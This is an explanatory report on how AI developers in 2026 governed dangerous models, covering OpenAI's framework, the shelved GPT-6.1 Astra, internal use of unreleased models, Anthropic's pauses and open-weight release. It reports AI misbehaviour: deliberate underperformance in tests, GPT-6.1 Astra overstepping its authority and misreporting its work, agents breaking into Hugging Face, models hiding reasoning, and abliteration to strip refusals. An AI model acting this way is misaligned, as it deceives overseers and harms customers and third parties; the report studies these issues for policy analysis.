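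Deliberate underperformance also undermines the thresholds, because a developer can reliably place a model at the right level only if the model performs as well as it can in the tests. Under the framework, OpenAI should work around this behaviour or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. This mattered little for Astra, which OpenAI had already placed at the top level, Critical. It would matter more for a model that appeared to fall just short of that level.

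### The model that failed on conduct

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved its plan to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The new model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

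The failure was partly a side effect of an improvement, since GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up on a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make a model push through obstacles without overstepping its limits. A locked file could be an obstacle to work around or a sign that the model should stop, and a model trained to finish tasks will more often treat it as an obstacle.

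Limiting release to a list of trusted customers would have been a poor solution, because a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is most likely to harm the customers using it, followed by anyone whose systems it reaches. OpenAI withheld the model from all customers, though it could continue to use it internally.

None of the framework's capability thresholds required this decision. They concern what a model can do, and GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale after reaching the highest one. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. The framework lists following instructions among the possible grounds for believing that a model won't cause severe harm, but it gives no minimum score that could be the "bar" Jain mentioned. So OpenAI's most restrictive decision of the autumn rested on its staff's judgement. The decision looks sensible, but outsiders could not have predicted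 it from the written rules, and they could not have pointed to a broken rule if OpenAI had released the model.

The commercial explanation for shelving the model is fairly weak, because OpenAI gave up an October launch and publicly admitted that its new flagship was worse than the old one in an important respect. But it still had products to sell, including GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released that autumn. A model that ignores instructions and misreports its work would also annoy paying customers, so even a company indifferent to public safety might have waited.

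OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after resuming training with the models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited two to seven weeks longer than they would have for an October launch. OpenAI had strong reasons not to delay further, since it was raising money and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or accepted more of it, outsiders would need both models' scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

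OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* prices the new Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both new models are rated Critical for hacking, including Sol, which costs about a quarter as much per token as the new Astra. If so, the label applied to OpenAI's everyday product within eleven weeks of the first release of a Critical model. The framework has no level above Critical, so the label can no longer distinguish an unusually dangerous hacking model from an ordinary new one.

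InfoCity also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. A model at that level helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The 2025 framework requires only better protection against theft for such a model.

### Whether self-set thresholds bind

A threshold binds a company if it makes the company do something it would rather not do. Astra's warning in August seems to have done this to some extent, since OpenAI delayed valuable work and paid for a lot of monitoring. But the company could have chosen different safeguards, a different pass mark or an earlier date without clearly breaking its rules.

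The rules also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Stating this exception is more honest than making a promise the company would abandon under pressure, but OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold.

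OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and the chief executive again makes the final decision. When the 2025 version came out, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of models that customers had retrained, though Fortune (2025) reported that he was glad to see the framework updated. That version also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the rules apply only to specific dangers that someone has named and can measure. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra supports this objection, because a tendency to overstep instructions does not fit well into a list of abilities.

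Anthropic changed its rules more drastically. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

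A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the rivals take the lead, and the public may face the same danger from less careful companies. A pledge the managers would never keep is also worse than none, because others may rely on it.

But the exception applies when a pledge is most needed, in a close race where every developer is tempted to cut corners. If two developers are level and both follow the new rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if both would gladly stop together. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. The public can learn about a danger from risk reports, but the reports don't oblige the company to stop. Anthropic proposes coordination as the remedy, and on 31 August it called on the industry to agree on safety and on the pace of development. That is consistent with its reason for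 dropping the pledge, but until there is an agreement, the public has only a proposal in place of the pledge.

Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview weeks after the pledge ended. OpenAI likewise shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although no threshold required it to. Google also limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, 9to5Google reported. A restricted launch alone doesn't show whether a company is obeying a threshold. GPT-6 Astra also went to selected organisations first, even though OpenAI had already declared it safe enough for the wider release due within days.

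Law may eventually make these documents harder for companies to ignore. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. A regulator can hold a company to what it has published, but the threat of enforcement gives a company that writes its own standard a reason to promise less.

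## Unreleased models used inside the companies that built them

OpenAI could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra internally after shelving it. An unreleased model may still write its developer's software, run experiments and help build its successor. The developer loses sales by withholding the model, but may widen its lead over competitors, who have to do the same work with weaker tools.

Developers have used AI to help build AI for years, mostly for routine jobs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei's examples from Anthropic, such as making calculations on its chips more efficient and writing code to filter data. At the other extreme is what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help, that successor builds the next one, and so on. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to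 soon.

The best outside evidence of how much internal use speeds up research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let it review internal data and interview staff between August and October. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, adds that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. Some of that AI was probably publicly available, so the estimate doesn't show how much the unreleased models contributed.

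### A lead without sales

A company can sell a model and use it internally at the same time, so internal use alone is no reason to withhold it. Withholding a model helps the company commercially because competitors can't write code with it or train their own models on its answers. The company can also do research on the chips that would have served customers.

This changes the sum a firm's managers face. In the earlier example, they would earn *B* = 10 from releasing a model broadly. If they sell it to nobody, *R* is zero, and they seem to value the harm avoided, *H*, at more than 10. But suppose that having the model to themselves is worth 7 in later income. Call this *L*, and count it separately from *R*. They withhold the model when

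*R* + *L* + *H* > *B*,

so *H* has to exceed only 3. If *L* were 11, they would withhold a model they thought harmless.

Outsiders can't observe *L*, but they can look at whether a company also limits its own use of the model. A company that does so gives up some of *L*, which makes a safety motive easier to believe.

The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei claimed in October that the company had held the model back for four months, counting from February, two months before Anthropic announced it. Amodei thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But keeping Mythos from customers didn't stop Anthropic from using it in research, so competitors may have caught up more in the products they could sell than in their ability to build the next models. Outsiders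 would need to know how much Anthropic's researchers used Mythos before June to judge how much the company gave up.

### What staff told Axios

By November, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their best models permanently in-house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the debate in Axios on 24 November, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed this was possible.

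The sources said in general terms that the models were hard to control in internal tests and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. One Axios headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which went further than some insiders did.

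An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen is a lot of anonymous sources for one report, and neither reply, as Mills quotes it, denies that such models exist. But she doesn't say how many of the sources work at each company, and some people she spoke to about the debate were outsiders. Worried employees are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but much weaker evidence of what most staff think or, since it contains no test results, of how dangerous the models are.

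Some people would keep the most capable models inside the companies that built them and give outsiders only limited access, through products for business, science or mathematics. This would make it harder for customers to misuse the models. It would protect less against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests of them.

Employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profit over safety, which people usually take to mean releasing a model too early. Under such an arrangement, however, if a model is valuable enough as a research tool, the profitable choice may be to use it heavily inside the company and withhold it from everyone else.

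### Publishing proofs and keeping the model

A company can publish a model's work without releasing the model. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many included proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets software check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, using an unreleased version of Claude.

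Mathematics is unusually well suited to releasing a model's results without releasing the model. A proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, so mathematicians can check it and build on it without access to the model. This gives them some of the model's benefit without giving anyone outside the company a new tool for hacking.

Outsiders can read a proof that an unreleased model produced, but they can't use the model on their own problems, and the proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, what they cost or how the model behaves in other work. The developer chooses the questions and gets publicity for a model that its competitors can neither use nor test. In some fields the output may be as dangerous as the model. If a model found a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption, publishing the method could do enormous damage even if nobody outside the company could use the model.

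### The limits Anthropic announced in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI developers needed to slow down, and described several limits that Anthropic had already placed on its own work or was about to. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. It wanted time to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay.

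Anthropic had also paused releases, though news reports disagreed about this. Amodei wrote in his essay that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", and separately that it had limited its own use of one model. ABC News described only a delay in training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned a release in its headline but was mostly about training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a public release, and quoted Amodei's statement about the release pause.

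So Anthropic did pause releases, and the six weeks apply only to training. The essay describes four measures:

| Measure | What Anthropic held back | What it could still do | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and development | Enough progress on safety and security by January; otherwise a longer delay |
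| Release pause | General release of some new frontier models | Sell the models already on the market | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Limit on internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Use it in a limited way | More testing and stronger monitoring |
| 14-day wait, as an experiment | Using a new model that advances the frontier to make later models more capable | Safety and security work, once Anthropic has approved the model for internal use | 14 days after training finishes |

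Anthropic still had models on the market during the release pause. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei dated the pause only as "recently", so it is unclear whether it began before or after those releases.

Protecting weights also benefits Anthropic commercially, because they are among its most valuable property. The limits on internal use are better evidence of precaution, because Anthropic gave up some of the benefit of having a powerful model to itself, and no customer would have noticed if it had used the model without those limits.

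### How much time the measures cost

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Those transfers could set Anthropic back more than the delay, since most of the staff came from the teams that build its models.

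A company can keep working while a training run is delayed. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use the time and chips for the later stages of their training. Outsiders can't rule this out because they saw neither the original schedule nor the work that replaced it.

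Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research would continue during it. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait while AI increasingly sped up its own development, he expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He favours the wait because it applies to every new frontier model, while the training delay affects only one. That reasoning is sound, although his estimates come from a speculative model.

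The 14-day wait would set research back little while models improve gradually and much more when they improve quickly. If a new model makes research 10% faster than the old one, going without it for 14 days loses 1.4 days of work at the old pace. If it doubles the speed, the loss is 14 days. Rapid improvement is also when researchers most need time to examine new models and when the company will be most tempted to make an exception to the rule.

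### The prospectus and the share price

Anthropic told investors about a delay before it told the public in the essay. Tech Trenches quotes the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, as saying that it had recently delayed pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and "slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It thus presented new models as a source of both income and faster progress.

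The prospectus is stronger evidence than the essay that Anthropic changed its schedule, because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors. It is weaker evidence of the size of the cost. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and the word "could" does not commit Anthropic to an estimate.

On the day of the essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. Someone might conclude that restraint was profitable, or that investors took the delay as an advertisement for how powerful the models were. One day's price can't support either conclusion, for several reasons:

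- The delay was partly old news, since investors could have read about it in October.
- MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds tracking them to buy. The shares were up only about 7% when the market opened.
- Unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption.
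- Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, built with help from Claude. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell as this passage drew attention.

The shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion.

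Tech Trenches acknowledges the index buying but still concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. Even this doesn't follow, because the shares might have risen further without the delay. If investors did welcome it, they may have expected fewer accidents or better relations with regulators, and we would learn little from that about why the managers chose it. Comparing Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies over several such announcements would be more informative.

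### Who can see internal use, and who can object

The public usually learns about internal use only when a company announces a result, someone leaks or something goes wrong, so customers can't complain about it before then. Employees see much more, but those who spoke to Axios did so anonymously, which suggests some feared the consequences of objecting openly.

Existing rules reach internal use only in places:

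- **The US voluntary review.** Under Executive Order 14409, officials get up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. If a developer never shares the model, that date never comes.
- **Export controls.** These might stop foreign employees from handling a model's weights, but American colleagues could carry on.
- **California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.** Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state can penalise a company for breaking the reporting rules, but the Act creates no system for approving or refusing internal use.
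- **The EU's AI Act.** A model that only its American developer uses will probably fall outside the Act, because nobody supplies it in the EU.

Written reports also depend on the company's good faith. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a developer could easily game a required risk report. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the California law and also keeps its own safety policy.

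Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, including METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with what it calls "employee-like access". According to thezvi, evaluators at the leading developers have not received the full access this promises, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could use that evidence to form its opinion, but readers of its report can't judge it.

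The 14-day wait would be a good test for these evaluators. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and safety work can be hard to separate from other research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful for building the next one. An evaluator could check a log of every job that used the new model during the 14 days and publish the number of doubtful cases without revealing trade secrets. Tech Trenches found no promise of such a log in the essay.

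Even an evaluator with full access who found a breach could only report it. Amodei wants the law to let the government block dangerous internal training and use. Until it does, the company that built the model decides whether to stop, even though it gains the most from continuing.

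## Open-weight models: when one developer's restraint is not shared

Anthropic can decide how its own staff use an unreleased model, but it cannot control what other developers publish. If one of them releases a comparable model for anyone to download, the people Anthropic turned away can use that one instead, and Anthropic's restriction no longer keeps those capabilities from them.

### Nobody can recall published weights

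A developer loses the controls that a hosted service provides once people can download the model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses that this loss is permanent, because anyone can copy the model to private machines and share it.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which teaches it to turn down dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) mentions one method, abliteration, which suppresses the internal pattern that makes a model refuse.

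A developer that publishes a model's weights decides on access for everyone, including developers who chose to hold back similar models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that deleting the file later has no practical effect because copies remain online. Even a limited release of weights is risky. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked it within about a week.

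A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't withdraw them once they are out, so it has good reason to test the model thoroughly first. This doesn't justify waiting forever, because people who would use the model well lose something every month they go without it.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That was reasonable when no model could yet complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks.

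### Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the same week that the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the shutdown order. Krikorian and other critics of the shutdown cited such releases as evidence that the dangerous abilities had already spread.

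CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 gives them limited support. CAISI published the results on 8 July, despite the reported instruction to stop publishing assessments. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress towards an exploit, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.2 had therefore caught up only with the model that came before the big improvement in writing exploits, so the shutdown did withhold something people couldn't simply download. There is less evidence on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, because CAISI's table of scores doesn't include it. But it came out slightly before GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, so Kimi K2.7-Code was probably no better.

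GLM-5.2's own safeguards offered little protection. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building an exploit for no stated purpose.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came closer to Mythos Preview. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview in April, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer on 41 exploit tasks, where Kimi K3 never managed to run its own commands on the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

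### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. It uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the best open model on 1 May matches the leader of 1 January, the lag that day is four months. Epoch then averages the daily lags.

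"Not significantly better" is a generous test, because the open model has to beat the older leader in only 5% of the simulated reruns that Epoch uses to allow for uncertainty in the scores. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months.

The true gap may be even larger, because Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public test results and developers sometimes withhold their best models. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that outside companies hosting an open model may run it badly and lower its private scores.

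AISI measured hacking ability separately. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at the simulated network attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short tasks more because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

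These figures describe how quickly open models matched the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. AISI warns that they don't predict how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought a large jump. A later estimate, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, puts the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking, so the gap may not be shrinking steadily.

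### What a few months can buy

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so four to seven months later is early August to early November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of safety work. Until the release, only selected security partners could test its hacking abilities, in controlled environments.

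Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* describes these skills as emergent and says they developed faster than expected. This is a little odd, since Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find flaws. Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploitation benchmarks. If that held on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would score at least 43%, about level with GPT-5.5 but possibly still well short of Mythos Preview.

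Independent evidence came in October, when Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received the update. Less than seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, attackers could download a model that did some of what Anthropic had worried about, whether or not GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

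A head start of this length can still help defenders. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to repair its systems. If it gets the model on the same day as attackers, it is exposed for nine months. If it starts repairs five months before attackers get the model, it is exposed for four. But if nobody tells the hospital about its flaws until attackers have the model too, it gains nothing from the restriction. The benefit therefore depends on how many defenders begin work during the delay. By early November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

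Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to achieve much of this. The company said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws. It had time to test its safeguards and warn some organisations, but most of them could not have finished their repairs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the continuing vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Closed developers can also renew the head start with each new model. Defenders with early access would then stay several months ahead of attackers who rely on open-weight models, as long as the lag lasts and nobody steals the closed model.

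### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the underlying problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In it, several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them mean well, but each can misjudge whether the action would do more good than harm, and anyone who thinks it would do more good goes ahead. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group, and the bigger the group, the more likely that somebody is far too optimistic.

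Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

Giving every developer a veto causes the opposite error. Suppose the model is safe and useful, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any one of them can block its release, the chance that the public goes without it is also 41%. A majority vote makes both errors much less likely.

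| Rule for five developers | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a useful model is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three must agree to release it | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can block it | 0.001% | 41% |

Releasing a model by mistake may be worse than vetoing it by mistake, because a group can reconsider a veto but nobody can recall published weights. The group might therefore reasonably require four votes out of five to release a model with the most dangerous abilities.

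Real developers don't err independently, because they use many of the same benchmarks and read the same research. If all five relied on one faulty test, they would be wrong together and the 41% would fall to 10%. The example also assumes honest mistakes, which better evidence would correct. But a company that already understands the danger may publish anyway, because it gains customers while other people bear most of the risk.

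Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence, treat one another's restraint as a warning, or follow a common procedure such as a vote. On this advice, Gokaslan and Cohen should have asked why other groups that had copied GPT-2 didn't release their copies. But restraint is weaker evidence of danger when it is profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so Z.ai has some reason to discount their caution. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which competes with OpenAI's products.

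### China considers a veto

Chinese companies make nearly all the up-to-date open-weight models, according to Transpacifica, so the Chinese government could come close to having a veto over the whole field. On 16 October 2026 it proposed to require licences for exporting the weights of advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it met any of three conditions:

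- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten. The draft names no ranking body, and the measures it allows include usage and training efficiency as well as ability.

China's draft export controls exempt weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. The government's motives also look mixed. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that foreigners could still use Chinese models through online services. If a model were refused a licence, the developer could therefore sell foreigners access to it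 instead of letting them download it for free, and the government could cut off that access.

Some Chinese developers were already becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Leaving attack techniques out of training should protect better than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals still has to supply the missing skill. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. That may not have been a precaution, since Alibaba had already kept its best model closed by April, apparently for business reasons.

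### Meta changes its mind twice

Meta used to be the best-known American supporter of open weights. It published Llama 2 in July 2023, free for research and commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest competitors, needed its permission.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended this approach in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also said that giving models away cost Meta little revenue, since it did not make its money by selling access to them, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* compares such strategies to Google's use of Android, which is free but brings people to services that earn money. Foster cites critics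 who call some claims of openness "open washing", because companies gain a reputation for it without disclosing enough to deserve it.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The following April Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Muse Spark scores 155 on Epoch's index, compared with 152 for Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published twelve days later. Muse Spark is probably the better model, though the margins of error overlap.

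The safety reason is plausible, but Meta's commercial position had changed too. Epoch lists Muse Spark as available through an API, and a company that can charge for access loses income by publishing the weights. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models. If danger explains why Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer but not Muse Spark, Meta's tests should show that Muse Spark was clearly more dangerous. The business explanation would be better if Muse Spark was merely more valuable.

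### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights argue that closed models put too much power in the hands of a few companies and governments. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives an order from the U.S. government. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days had no such protection. Companies can also switch between open models more easily. Oversea-Chinese Banking in Singapore built about 30 internal tools on open models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and says this keeps it from depending on any one of them.

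Competition also lowers prices. AISI estimated that, on tasks both models solved reliably, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6. Lower prices help criminals just as much. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Attackers do use open models, then, but they might have succeeded without them.

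Outside scrutiny is a sound but limited argument for releasing weights. Some safety research requires them, and AISI does such research itself. But weights alone don't reveal how a developer made its model. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports that developers disclosed the training data for nearly 80% of popular models on Hugging Face in 2022, but only 39% in 2025. Researchers could also study the weights without a public release if a developer gave them supervised access, although the developer could then turn away critics.

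For poorer users, a free licence removes only one obstacle. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026) points out that the data, computing power and expertise needed to use a model are still concentrated elsewhere. But people don't have to run the model themselves. When anyone may host it, companies can compete to offer it cheaply, and a university in Nairobi can adapt it to local languages without asking permission.

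Hugging Face provides the strongest example for defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping with the investigation, so the company used GLM-5.2. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one such attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI considers this overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can do so in a week.

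Krikorian makes a broader version of Delangue's argument, that openness favours defenders because they outnumber attackers and are better organised. That may be true of large software projects, but most defenders still have to wait for someone to write and install a repair. Hugging Face's experience is better evidence that safeguards can block legitimate work in an emergency. A trusted access programme could also have solved that problem if Hugging Face had joined one before the attack. With an open model, the company did not have to plan ahead or apply for access that could be refused.

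Releasing model weights spreads the use of current models more than control over future ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's Rakuten built its largest model on DeepSeek's weights, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's. Both can keep using the weights they have, whatever Beijing decides, but they depend on Chinese companies for the next version unless they can train their own.

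Releasing a model openly also gives no say to the people it might harm, as Shevlane argued. The White House's voluntary review reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. Officials can therefore use it to delay a hosted model, which its developer could switch off at any time, but not a downloadable model, which nobody could switch off.

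## Proposals for public standards and independent testing

In most cases so far, either the company that built a model or officials working without published rules decided who could use it. By December 2026, companies, legislators and researchers had proposed several other ways to decide. The proposals differ on who writes the standard, who tests the model, who can block a release and who can appeal.

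| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who can appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The companies | The company and an external auditor | Only the company | Nobody |
| State disclosure laws | Each developer, in a published framework | The developer | Nobody, though a state can seek fines | The developer, against a fine |
| Licensing, as Anthropic proposes | Congress and a federal agency | A government agency or approved private evaluators | The government, because of four named risks | Unclear, though Anthropic wants protection against arbitrary decisions |
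| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Each developer, but outsiders judge whether the largest developers' rules are good enough | Independent auditors and licensed verifiers | The government, in an emergency | The developer, to officials and, within limits, to a court |
| Private verification | Private bodies that the government authorises | The same bodies | Nobody, but an uncertified developer gets no protection from lawsuits | Unclear |
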